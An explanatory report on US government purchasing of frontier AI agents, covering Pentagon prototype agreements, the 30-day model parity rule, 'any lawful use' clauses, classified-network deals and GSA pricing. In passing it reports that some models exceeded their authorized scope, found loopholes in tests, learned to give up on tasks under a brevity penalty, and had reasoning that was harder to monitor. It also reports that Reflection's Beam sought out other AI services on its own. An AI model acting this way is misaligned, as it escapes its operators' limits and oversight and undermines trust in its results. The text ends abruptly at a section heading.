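# How governments and national-security agencies buy frontier AI agents

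## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In 2024, governments were mostly trying out chatbots built on these models. Since then, they have moved on to contracts for agents, which are models set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools and with little supervision. American purchases, especially military ones, are the best documented.

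Many of these buyers work where mistakes have serious consequences. An intelligence analyst's error can put the wrong building on a target list. Such a buyer might want a weaker system that behaves the same way every time, or the most capable agent on the market because a rival could have it too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has argued for staying at the frontier. He told reporters that depending on a model that had fallen behind would leave troops in a "suboptimal" position (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). What agencies buy, and what they then allow the product to do, is better evidence of their preferences than a senior buyer's statements, though harder to interpret. Those preferences matter to developers because a conservative tier, a version made deliberately less capable or less autonomous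 in exchange for predictability, costs money to build and needs customers.

Buyers have reason to be cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, concluded that current techniques can lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Agents add to the risk because they act on their own, which leaves people less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

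That assessment covers evidence published before December 2025, and the models have changed since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its September 2026 flagship, describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorized scope when given a difficult or impossible task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when run without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. If this result holds outside OpenAI's own tests, the stronger model is also more likely to stay within its authorized scope, and a buyer gives up less predictability for power than one might think. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It is therefore unclear how much predictability a buyer would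 gain by choosing a weaker model.

### How developers make these models

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, or pretraining-only model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is trained only to continue a document. Given a question, it may answer or it may list more questions, since both are plausible continuations.

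Developers then refine the base model, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, which means showing it examples of the behaviour they want. Next they use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for results. The developer sets a task, such as fixing a bug, and has the model attempt it several times. A grader scores each attempt; for code, the grader can be a program that checks whether the repaired software works. Training then makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical paper on an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download), describes a training system that filters out tasks on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, because the model can only learn from a difference in scores.

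Two kinds of RL matter for government buyers. RL from human feedback rewards the answers people prefer, which is a large part of why chatbots are polite and helpful. RL with verifiable rewards reinforces correct answers on tasks that a grader can check, such as mathematics and programming. Developers rely on this second kind to produce reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer.

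An agent is such a model plus software that gives it memory, a browser or control of a computer, and lets it plan and act repeatedly. Developers increasingly run reinforcement learning with the model inside this software. The MiMo team mixed tasks from many environments and agent set-ups in one training run, so its model practised acting as an agent during training.

RL matters to a cautious buyer because rewarding results can also reinforce shortcuts that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often find loopholes in the tests they face. But less RL would not automatically make a product safer, since OpenAI credits the reasoning that its models learn through RL with helping them follow the company's policies and resist attempts to get round its safety rules.

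Anyone who buys a current frontier model gets one trained with a lot of RL, whether or not the contract mentions it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) says that RL compute rose more than tenfold between two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3, and describes a similar leap from Grok-3 to Grok-4. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used in model development, describes reasoning models as rapidly becoming the default, and found that RL was the most energy-intensive stage after pretraining for the reasoning models it examined. Developers seldom publish their RL budgets, so the claim that Claude and Gemini were also trained with a lot of RL rests on the general trend and on what those models can do, rather than on a disclosed figure.

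A large amount of RL can still be small relative to pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, only 3.75% of its pretraining computation. Even a small share can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Choosing an open-weight supplier doesn't avoid RL. The MiMo team, for example, spent $2.6 million on RL for the larger of its two models and $0.9 million for the smaller. A model with little RL of its own may also have learned by imitating the outputs of a heavily trained one, which is called distillation. An agency that orders "the latest model" is therefore ordering RL, but we can't tell from the order whether the agency wanted it.

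### Four properties that buyers and vendors can set separately

People often talk about "powerful" and "safe" models as if there were one dial. There are at least four.

Capability is what the model can do at its best. Autonomy is how much the surrounding system allows the model to do, which depends on the tools it can reach, the permissions it holds, and how long it may run before a person checks its work. Training here means only how much reinforcement learning (RL) the model has had. Permissiveness is how rarely the model refuses requests, whether the refusal comes from training or from a filter the vendor added.

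GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI in unclassified work, shows that a capable model can be deployed with little autonomy. It carries frontier models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yet one official told Vincent in September 2026 that the portal had no API access (the connection through which other software calls a model), could not work inside an email inbox, and did not let the official build agents. The same official claimed to finish in 20 minutes, with a private Claude subscription at home, what took four hours on government systems. That is one anonymous user's estimate. Access also evidently varies, since the portal's task force was already teaching sailors to build agents in July.

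Contracts can also restrict an agent's autonomy without changing its capability or training. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its defense contracts do not allow its technology to be used for "high-stakes automated decisions".

Permissiveness can also be set separately. Without its production safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's public version refuses to write any proof-of-concept exploits, but the company planned to loosen the safeguards for participants in its Daybreak programme. OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more often for users it flags as potentially high risk.

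Military customers have instead pushed for fewer restrictions. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Google and xAI removed some model-level restrictions for the Pentagon, while OpenAI offered the ordinary ChatGPT with its usual guardrails. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) published a contract document with a request for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation.

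To a developer, a model that declines a doubtful request is behaving conservatively, but to a soldier who needs an answer, it has failed without warning. A buyer who wants a predictable product could therefore want one that rarely refuses. A federal appeals court cited past refusals among its reasons for upholding the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

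The separation has limits. A vendor or an agency can change autonomy and permissiveness for individual customers after the main training is over. Capability and RL are much harder to separate. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing part of recent progress to techniques applied after pretraining, so a buyer who insisted on little RL would, at present, have to accept a weaker model.

### Reading a purchase as evidence

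Economists use the term "revealed preference" when they infer what people want from what they buy. The inference is sound when the buyer could have chosen an alternative on similar terms and knew how the options differed. Government AI purchases often don't meet these conditions.

Agencies sometimes had no alternative to buy. None of the four companies with Pentagon prototype agreements has publicly advertised a version of its newest model without RL, so no agency has had the chance to turn one down. Even among ordinary products, agencies can have little choice. Michael described the Pentagon as having been "solely reliant on one model" before it began adding others. Years of Claude use on classified systems may show that officials liked Claude, or equally that it was the only model they had.

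Price and politics can also decide which product agencies use. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes an offer that gave federal agencies Claude for a nominal $1. The offer was due to expire on October 31, 2026, and to be followed by a 40% discount on usage-based prices. An agency needs almost no preference for Claude to accept it at $1. Usage under the new terms will be more informative, because agencies will pay for what they consume. The administration also ordered agencies to stop using Claude in a dispute over contract terms, and by September 2026 Michael put the transition of classified work at about 90%. That migration is not good evidence of how well Claude performed. Michael also said that users of Maven, a military data and targeting system, liked the newer ChatGPT versions better and found Grok much faster, but he was defending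 the switch during litigation and offered no test results.

An agency in a hurry may take the newest model because it is the newest, without checking how a simpler one would do the job. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that competition with other states can reduce an institution's tolerance for deep evaluation. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) adds that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its department-wide testing of major weapons systems.

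The best evidence that agencies choose "the most capable agent" would be a case where an agency had approved both a bolder and a more restrained product on its network, at comparable prices, then tested both and gave the bolder one high-stakes work. A written demand for autonomy is weaker evidence but still useful. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* describes such a demand from the Army, which wants an "agentic, autonomous" platform to defend its networks because manual review and human action leave it exposed. The pilot is worth a combined total of only $2.6 million, so it is better evidence of what the Army wants than of what it trusts.

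A buyer paying as much or more for a less capable agent would be evidence for the conservative answer. For example, an agency might keep an older model after a newer one was approved for its network, or require a vendor to freeze a version, and give predictability as the reason. Buying narrow tools is weaker evidence. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that Army recruiters use a chatbot named Staff Sgt. Star, which draws on a curated set of approved process documents and guidance. It also describes an agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The Army wanted both, for different jobs, and recruiting questions are hardly high-stakes.

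An agency that buys the strongest model and then switches off its tools has shown a preference for limited autonomy. It has also passed up a weaker model, which counts against demand for a conservative tier of weaker models. The purchase gives no direct evidence about buyers' preferences on RL, because that would require a choice between two models of similar capability that had received different amounts of it.

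### The procurement vocabulary

In July 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI through a prototype "other transaction agreement". The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* describes this as a flexible type of agreement outside the standard federal procurement rules, used here for two years of work on agent prototypes. It lets officials move quickly and try out something that is not yet a finished product.

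Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) confirms this figure from documents released under a freedom-of-information lawsuit. It is a contract ceiling, the most the government may spend, and the amount the government has committed can be far smaller. Because the four ceilings are equal, they also don't show which company the Pentagon preferred.

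Before anyone can use a model on a government network, the system around it needs a formal security approval, called an authorization to operate. The approval covers matters such as access control and data handling, and an approved system can still give wrong answers. The Defense Department grades cloud services by Impact Level (IL). IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data and IL6 covers secret data. Officials also use IL7 informally for more highly classified networks. These approvals determine which models people can use. In February 2026, Albergotti noted, Claude had clearance for top-secret work and ChatGPT did not, so a user on a top-secret network could not have chosen ChatGPT, however good it was.

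### A short chronology

- May 2024: Microsoft had put a GPT-4 service on a cloud isolated from the internet for US intelligence agencies, Bloomberg reported.
- November 2024: Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude in an IL6 environment.
- July 2025: The Pentagon chose four companies to build agent prototypes, as Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported.
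- January 2026: The Pentagon issued an AI strategy, announced plans for Grok on its networks, and demanded that vendors make new models deployable within 30 days of public release (the "model parity rule").
- February 9, 2026: OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would come to GenAI.mil.
- March 2026: The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two restrictions on military use.
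- August 31, 2026: ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, more than six months after OpenAI's announcement, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.
- September 3, 2026: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale.
- September 25, 2026: A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation of Anthropic, a month after a California court had struck down a parallel one.
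- October 27, 2026: Anthropic announced discounted, usage-based pricing for federal, state and local agencies through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency.
- November 18, 2026: The administration urged the full appeals court to deny Anthropic a rehearing, as Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported; the request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

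## What the defense contracts ask for

OpenAI signed the first of the Pentagon's four prototype agreements in June 2025. Anthropic, Google and xAI followed on July 14. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the department's central AI office, made all four awards as prototype other transaction agreements, each with a $200 million ceiling.

### How much money the 2025 agreements committed

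The CDAO committed about 1% of the ceiling at the start. The initial commitment to OpenAI was $1,999,998, according to the Pentagon notice reproduced in *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* on the contract-tracking site HigherGov. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* gives the same figure for Anthropic, as does EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) for Google. The remaining notice, in EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025), names AIQ Phase LLC, which is apparently xAI's contracting entity, since the notice has the right date and the next agreement number in the sequence.

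The four companies therefore started with about $8 million between them. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* reported that the total would reach $800 million only if the CDAO exercised every option in all four contracts.

By March 31, 2026, OpenAI's figure had risen by only one dollar, to $1,999,999, even though OpenAI had signed an amendment in February to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon may be paying for that work in some other way. US Cyber Command, for example, has its own one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training" and has committed the full $3.5 million, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*. The Pentagon therefore spends more than $2 million on OpenAI, but the $200 million figure is not a reliable measure of its spending.

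Anthropic describes its agreement as lasting two years, but the Pentagon's notices estimated that the work would finish in July 2026, after about one year. OpenAI's agreement was originally due to end in June 2026, but an amendment moved the date to June 2027. A one-year term with an option for a second year would explain both Anthropic's description and the Pentagon's estimate.

The follow-on production contract may be worth more to a vendor than the prototype agreement itself. Under section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code, a prototype agreement can provide for a production contract that the Pentagon may award to the same company without a new competition. To qualify, the company must have been chosen competitively for the prototype and have completed it successfully. HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as competed, through a "program solicitation", which suggests that it could meet the competition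 condition. The same page lists the number of bidders as "not applicable", so we can't tell whether any bidders lost.

This route gives a company a reason to accept a small prototype award, perhaps even at a loss. It also makes the definition of a successful prototype very important, because a company that meets it can move to production without competing again.

### What the Pentagon meant by "agentic AI workflows"

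CDAO (2025) said in July that the awards would help the department "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". An agentic workflow is a sequence of steps for completing a piece of work, with some of the steps done by an agent. When OpenAI won its award, a CDAO official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the project would go beyond the department's existing language models. The outlet compared the planned agents to virtual personal assistants that take over routine tasks.

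The Pentagon therefore asked for autonomy from the beginning, although the public examples were mostly undramatic. OpenAI mentioned improving how service members and their families get health care, making acquisition data easier to examine, and supporting cyber defense. It also said that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies. Within a year, the Pentagon was trying to remove such conditions from its contracts.

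The contract documents describe wider ambitions. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of them, many heavily redacted, through the freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Intended applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". That description could cover both an agent that schedules medical appointments and one that helps choose targets, and a sensible buyer would want very different amounts of caution from each.

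### What the companies and the Pentagon agreed to exchange

All four agreements also include an information-sharing provision. In Biddle's account, the exchange covers the following:

- The Pentagon can give the companies benchmark datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.
- The companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and where they expect the technology to go, and they comment on the department's adoption strategy.
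- Engineers and policy experts from the companies take part in tabletop exercises, which are simulations of real situations, with defense officials.
- The companies forecast the risks of coming models, so that the department can "avoid strategic surprise".
- Google leads seminars on "responsible AI" and briefs officials on how adversaries use AI.

The benchmark datasets could matter a lot for how developers train their models, because reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards requires problems with known answers, such as these military ones. The agreements also include "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. But a company can refine a product without RL, for example by rewriting its instructions or giving it better tools, and Biddle quotes no language that mentions RL. The Pentagon offered the companies material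 they could use for RL, and seems to have let them choose the method.

Risk forecasting is the closest thing to a request for caution in these documents. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. The objection is serious here because the same companies may be hoping for production contracts. But a developer knows things about an unreleased model that no outsider can, so the Pentagon has reason to ask for its forecasts. Those forecasts don't oblige anyone to act, so an official could read an accurate warning about the next model and still deploy it.

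Biddle's account does not include a test that a prototype has to pass. "Military advantage" could mean that an agent is faster than staff officers, more accurate, or less prone to failure, and these would favour different products. When the Pentagon announced the awards, Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the four commercial models would probably not meet the usual defense thresholds for critical military-supporting systems. DefenseScoop added that some experimental and research contracts might not require testing or risk assessments. If these agreements fall into that group, a company could finish a prototype without the Pentagon measuring how predictable it was.

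The companies' obligations grew as the work went on, though the government redacted its descriptions of the new deliverables. OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 provides for company engineers to work alongside military users, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The government redacted all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. Biddle found no such section in the papers for Google or xAI, but was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, so the comparison proves little. Another document in the release, whose status OpenAI and the Pentagon dispute, includes a request for models with "minimal refusal rates".

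### The January 2026 memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out what he wanted from AI vendors in a six-page strategy memorandum on January 9 (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force and started seven "pace-setting projects" to show how. Each project has a single leader who reports progress monthly, and had six months to give users a first demonstration.

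The seven projects include GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, and two that are specifically about agents. Agent Network is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The memorandum does not specify which steps an agent may carry out and which it may only advise on, but Agent Network puts agents much closer to decisions about force than the virtual assistants of June 2025 were. Enterprise Agents is to produce a playbook for building and deploying agents in office work.

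#### The model parity rule

Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He directed the CDAO to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the newest models are in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases. The order formally binds the CDAO, and it affects vendors through the department's choice of supplier. The memorandum gives the criterion no numerical weight and sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

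Thirty days is a short time to move the model to servers that the government accepts, connect it to the department's software and secure any approvals the change requires. Hegseth listed authorizations to operate, testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

In practice, the department has tolerated a long delay. ChatGPT became available on GenAI.mil more than six months after OpenAI announced it. This is only one case, and adding a new vendor is probably harder than updating an approved product, but it suggests that the rule has so far worked as a target that a vendor can miss without being dropped.

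The rule compares the model a vendor has deployed for the military with the newest model the same vendor has released to the public, not with other vendors' models. A mediocre developer that delivers every release within a week satisfies it, while a much better developer that takes two months fails. The rule therefore selects for prompt delivery of new models, and it selects for capability only if the vendors under consideration are already at the frontier.

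This rule has a drawback for cautious users. If an intelligence analyst has spent three months learning which questions a model tends to get wrong, some of that knowledge goes out of date when a new version arrives, and the new version may fail on questions the old one got right. The memorandum does not forbid vendors from keeping the older model available, but they get no credit for it under the criterion.

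The rule also has a safety argument in its favor. If newer models are better at staying within their authorized scope, as OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessor suggests, then an agency that keeps an old model also keeps that model's faults. Hegseth makes a version of this argument when he describes frontier models as becoming "smarter and more robust every day". But the improvement has to be checked for each new model and each kind of work, and the same memorandum treats testing as a possible obstacle.

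The head of the department wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. This is the most direct answer to the question of predictability in these documents, but it is about how fast to deploy AI in general. It doesn't show which of two agents a targeting officer would choose.

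#### "Responsible AI" and "any lawful use"

The memorandum's passage on responsible AI has the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Hegseth objects to models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and he wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

Each objection came with an order. The CDAO had 90 days, until April 9, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity", which were to become another primary procurement criterion. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment had 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The clause that Anthropic and the Pentagon later fought over came from this second order.

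An "any lawful use" clause changes who decides how the Pentagon may use a model. In June 2025, OpenAI could say that its usage policies limited what the Pentagon did with its models. Under the clause, the limit is the law, and government lawyers will usually be the first to interpret it. The clause doesn't by itself alter the model, so a model trained to decline certain requests will still decline them unless the vendor changes it or supplies a different version. Hegseth's phrase about models free from constraints leaves it unclear whether he wanted to change only the contract terms or the models too.

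#### What a vendor would optimize for

To win business under this memorandum, a company would prepare its government version early enough to deliver it within a month of the public launch. It would drop its contractual limits on lawful uses and try to do well on the objectivity benchmarks. It would also build a product that connects easily to other companies' software, because Hegseth told programme managers to insist on components that the department can replace at commercial speed.

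Then it would try to get as many people as possible to use the product. The memorandum tells the CDAO to establish measures of "usage and mission impact", and says that future funding decisions will rest mainly on them. It also calls for metrics of deployment speed and cycle time, the time a process takes from start to finish. These measures could reward reliability indirectly, since people tend to stop using a tool that embarrasses them, but they could also penalize restraint. An agent that pauses to ask a person before each risky step will look slower than one that carries on, and the delay will be visible in cycle time long before any benefit from preventing accidents is.

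Neither primary criterion directly measures predictability or restraint. The objectivity benchmarks come closest, because a truthful model is dependable in one sense, but Hegseth introduced them to address ideology. The memorandum has no criterion for whether an agent behaves consistently, stays within its permissions, or stops when it is unsure.

Some rules outside the memorandum still impose restraint. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted in a July letter to Hegseth, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Such rules restrict what the department may field, but they don't give a vendor with a more cautious model an advantage over its competitors.

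### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its secret (IL6) and more highly classified (IL7) networks. The first announcement named seven companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined a few hours later. The Department of War's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, says the networks will use the companies' products for "lawful operational use", so the principle of the January order was in place two months before the order's deadline.

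"Agreement" here covered deals at different stages. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalizing details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The announcements listed no payments or dates when users would get the models.

According to the release, the aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock", where a customer can't easily leave a supplier. Emil Michael said more bluntly that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and complained that the one partner the department had relied on was unwilling to work on the department's terms. He evidently meant Anthropic, which was missing from the list, though its Claude was already in use on classified networks.

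Regardless of which company has the best model, buying from several protects the Pentagon if one withdraws, raises its prices or suffers a breach. It might also make AI more dependable, since an analyst could ask two models the same question and check more closely where they disagree. But it also requires more testing, because each model fails in its own way and, under the January memorandum, is supposed to be updated with every public release.

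The eight companies also provide less diversity than eight rival developers of frontier models would. Michael divided them into open-source suppliers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies, and named Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure. Some of the eight also depend on each other, and Reflection is the clearest example. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company as backed by Nvidia and reports that it agreed in June to pay SpaceX $6.3 billion for computing. Reflection also used Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services during training, so four of the other seven companies on the list had a part in producing its model.

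In a letter dated July 6, Warren asked for the full terms of all eight agreements, whether the terms were identical, and how the department had chosen the companies. She complained that the Pentagon had offered only the quantity of use as evidence of success. In its May release, the Pentagon said that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. It added that many tasks now take days instead of months, but gave no figures for accuracy or errors. Warren is a critic of the administration's military policy, and her questions are not findings. They show, however, that two months after the announcement, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee still did not know how the Pentagon had chosen its suppliers.

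### Reflection's agreement came before its model

Reflection is the most unusual company on the list, and Warren asked about it specifically. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded it in March 2024, and as of May 2026 it had not released a model. The Pentagon may have seen private work, but outsiders could not compare Reflection's product with others.

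The company unveiled its first model, Beam, on October 5 and released the weights on October 16, five and a half months after the Pentagon's announcement. Beam is designed for coding and agent tasks, and its licence lets buyers run and alter it freely. The system around Beam still needs approval before the model can be used on a classified network.

Beam is competitive with other open-weight models but is not the best of them. It scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. Three Chinese models scored higher, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026): GLM 5.2 (81.0), Kimi K3 (88.3) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (90.6). Z.ai had already replaced GLM 5.2 with a newer version when Beam appeared. Chinese models are hardly realistic options for the Pentagon, but Reflection also has American competition. Meta released Muse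 Spark Open the day before Beam's weights came out, and calls it the most capable American open-weight model.

Reflection's main claim is that Beam does about as well as GLM 5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with a quarter to a third of the computation. Help Net Security treats the comparison as a rough guide because the company's formula leaves out several parts of the computation, such as processing the prompt.

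Reflection trained Beam with a four-week RL run that it describes as one of the largest by any open-weight developer. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that the run used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Reflection rewarded results and penalized the model for writing more than it needed to. Antonoglou explained that if a team applies this penalty naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up is the easiest way to be brief. His solution was to do much more RL, until the model learned to solve the task while being brief.

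The training also led Beam, when it had web access, to seek out and question other companies' language models and to call outside services that read documents. Help Net Security considers this behaviour useful in an agent, but advises logging it before giving Beam access to a network. A classified network would cut Beam off from public services, but it could still seek help from internal ones and send information to a system that should not have it.

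Reflection trained a separate version for safety and then combined the two through distillation. When it unveiled Beam, it was still running its final safety tests and planned to publish the results with the weights. None of this was public when the Pentagon signed, so officials can't have chosen Beam for its published record on capability or safety. The Pentagon also didn't get a model with little RL by signing an open-weight company.

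### Whether the contracts select for capability

In July 2025 the Pentagon's CDAO said it wanted "the most advanced AI capabilities U.S. industry has to offer", and all four companies it chose were frontier developers. A firm selling a simple, narrow and very predictable tool would not have fitted that announcement. To that extent, the Pentagon selected for capability when it made the agreements, before any individual purchase.

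The Pentagon showed no visible preference among the four companies it admitted, though. As far as the award notices show, it started each with $1,999,998. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* reported that the companies would compete for task orders, which are instructions to do particular pieces of work. Any choice between models would show up in those orders or in the tests behind them. The Pentagon has published no comparison of the four. A year after the awards, Warren was still asking what tests it used to compare the accuracy of different companies' models, and how it decided which model suited a given job.

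Capability explains the May agreements less well. The Pentagon left out Anthropic, whose model its users already had on classified networks, after the two sides failed to agree on permitted uses. It included Reflection, which had no public model. Officials who cared only about performance would have found either decision hard to justify. Both make more sense if the Pentagon was choosing American companies that would accept its terms and serve as alternatives to other suppliers.

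A vendor with a more restrained agent could probably sign agreements like these. It would have to accept "any lawful use" and deliver new versions within 30 days, but the 30 days start only when the vendor releases a model to the public. A developer could therefore spend six months testing each model before release without being penalized under the parity rule. It would be at a disadvantage if the Pentagon compared its latest model with a competitor's newer and stronger one, but the published terms don't specify whether the Pentagon does this.

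## How civilian agencies buy the same models

Civilian agencies mostly buy finished products, and they can get models from all four of the Pentagon's prototype suppliers through the General Services Administration (GSA). In April 2025 GSA started OneGov, a programme to negotiate prices once for the whole government. Before that, agencies bargained separately and often paid different prices for the same software, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*.

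### The dollar deals and what replaced them

Between August 6 and September 25, 2025, GSA announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all at nominal prices. OpenAI promised agencies its "leading frontier models" in *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025). Anthropic's deal included new capabilities as they came out, according to Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* (2025). Agencies that signed up therefore got frontier models by default.

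Two of the four companies have since moved to charging for usage. The right-hand column below comes from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list that GSA updated on November 25, 2026. (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence".)

| Product | Offer in 2025 | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency for one year | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 for one year | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
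| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency through 2026 | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

The original price of Claude is slightly unclear. GSA's (2025) headline advertised it as "just $1", while FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* describes the offer as $1 per user. An agency with 10,000 staff would pay $1 under the first reading and $10,000 under the second, but even $1 per user is far below ordinary software prices. ChatGPT Enterprise cost agencies $191 per user per year before OpenAI's deal with GSA, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

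### Why a dollar purchase says little about preference

Suppose a vendor had offered a more restrained model at half the price of its best one. With the best model priced at $191 per user, an agency with 1,000 users would have saved $95,500 a year by choosing the restrained one, compared with 50 cents when the best model was $1 for the whole agency. The nominal price removed the financial reason to consider a weaker model, even for agencies whose work didn't need a strong one.

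An agency also didn't have to rank the products, because it could take ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok together for $1.89. GSA intended the offers partly as trials. Laura Stanton, who runs its acquisition service, said in GSA's announcement of the new ChatGPT terms that agencies had wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy purchase. An agency still had to spend staff time on security and training, so accepting an offer showed only that it thought a chatbot was worth that time.

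Agencies now pay for ChatGPT and Claude by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. The ChatGPT discount is the same percentage across OpenAI's models, so a small model listed at a fifth of the flagship's price still costs a fifth as much after the discount. Agencies can again save money by choosing smaller models, and also by limiting their use of agents, which use tokens at every step of a task.

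But an agency that chooses a small model to save money has not shown that it wants predictability. Agencies could also restrict agents to control spending rather than for safety. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* cites warnings from two research firms, Gartner's that usage-based prices make costs hard to predict and Forrester's that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits.

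The Department of Health and Human Services seems to have chosen Claude more deliberately. It announced in October that it intended to award a contract for the model without competition, according to a Nextgov report cited in The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). But if the department's staff had already built their work around Claude, the contract could reflect the difficulty of switching as much as a preference for the model. FedScoop describes agencies more generally as contending with "dependency on promotional pricing".

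### USAi, where agencies can compare models

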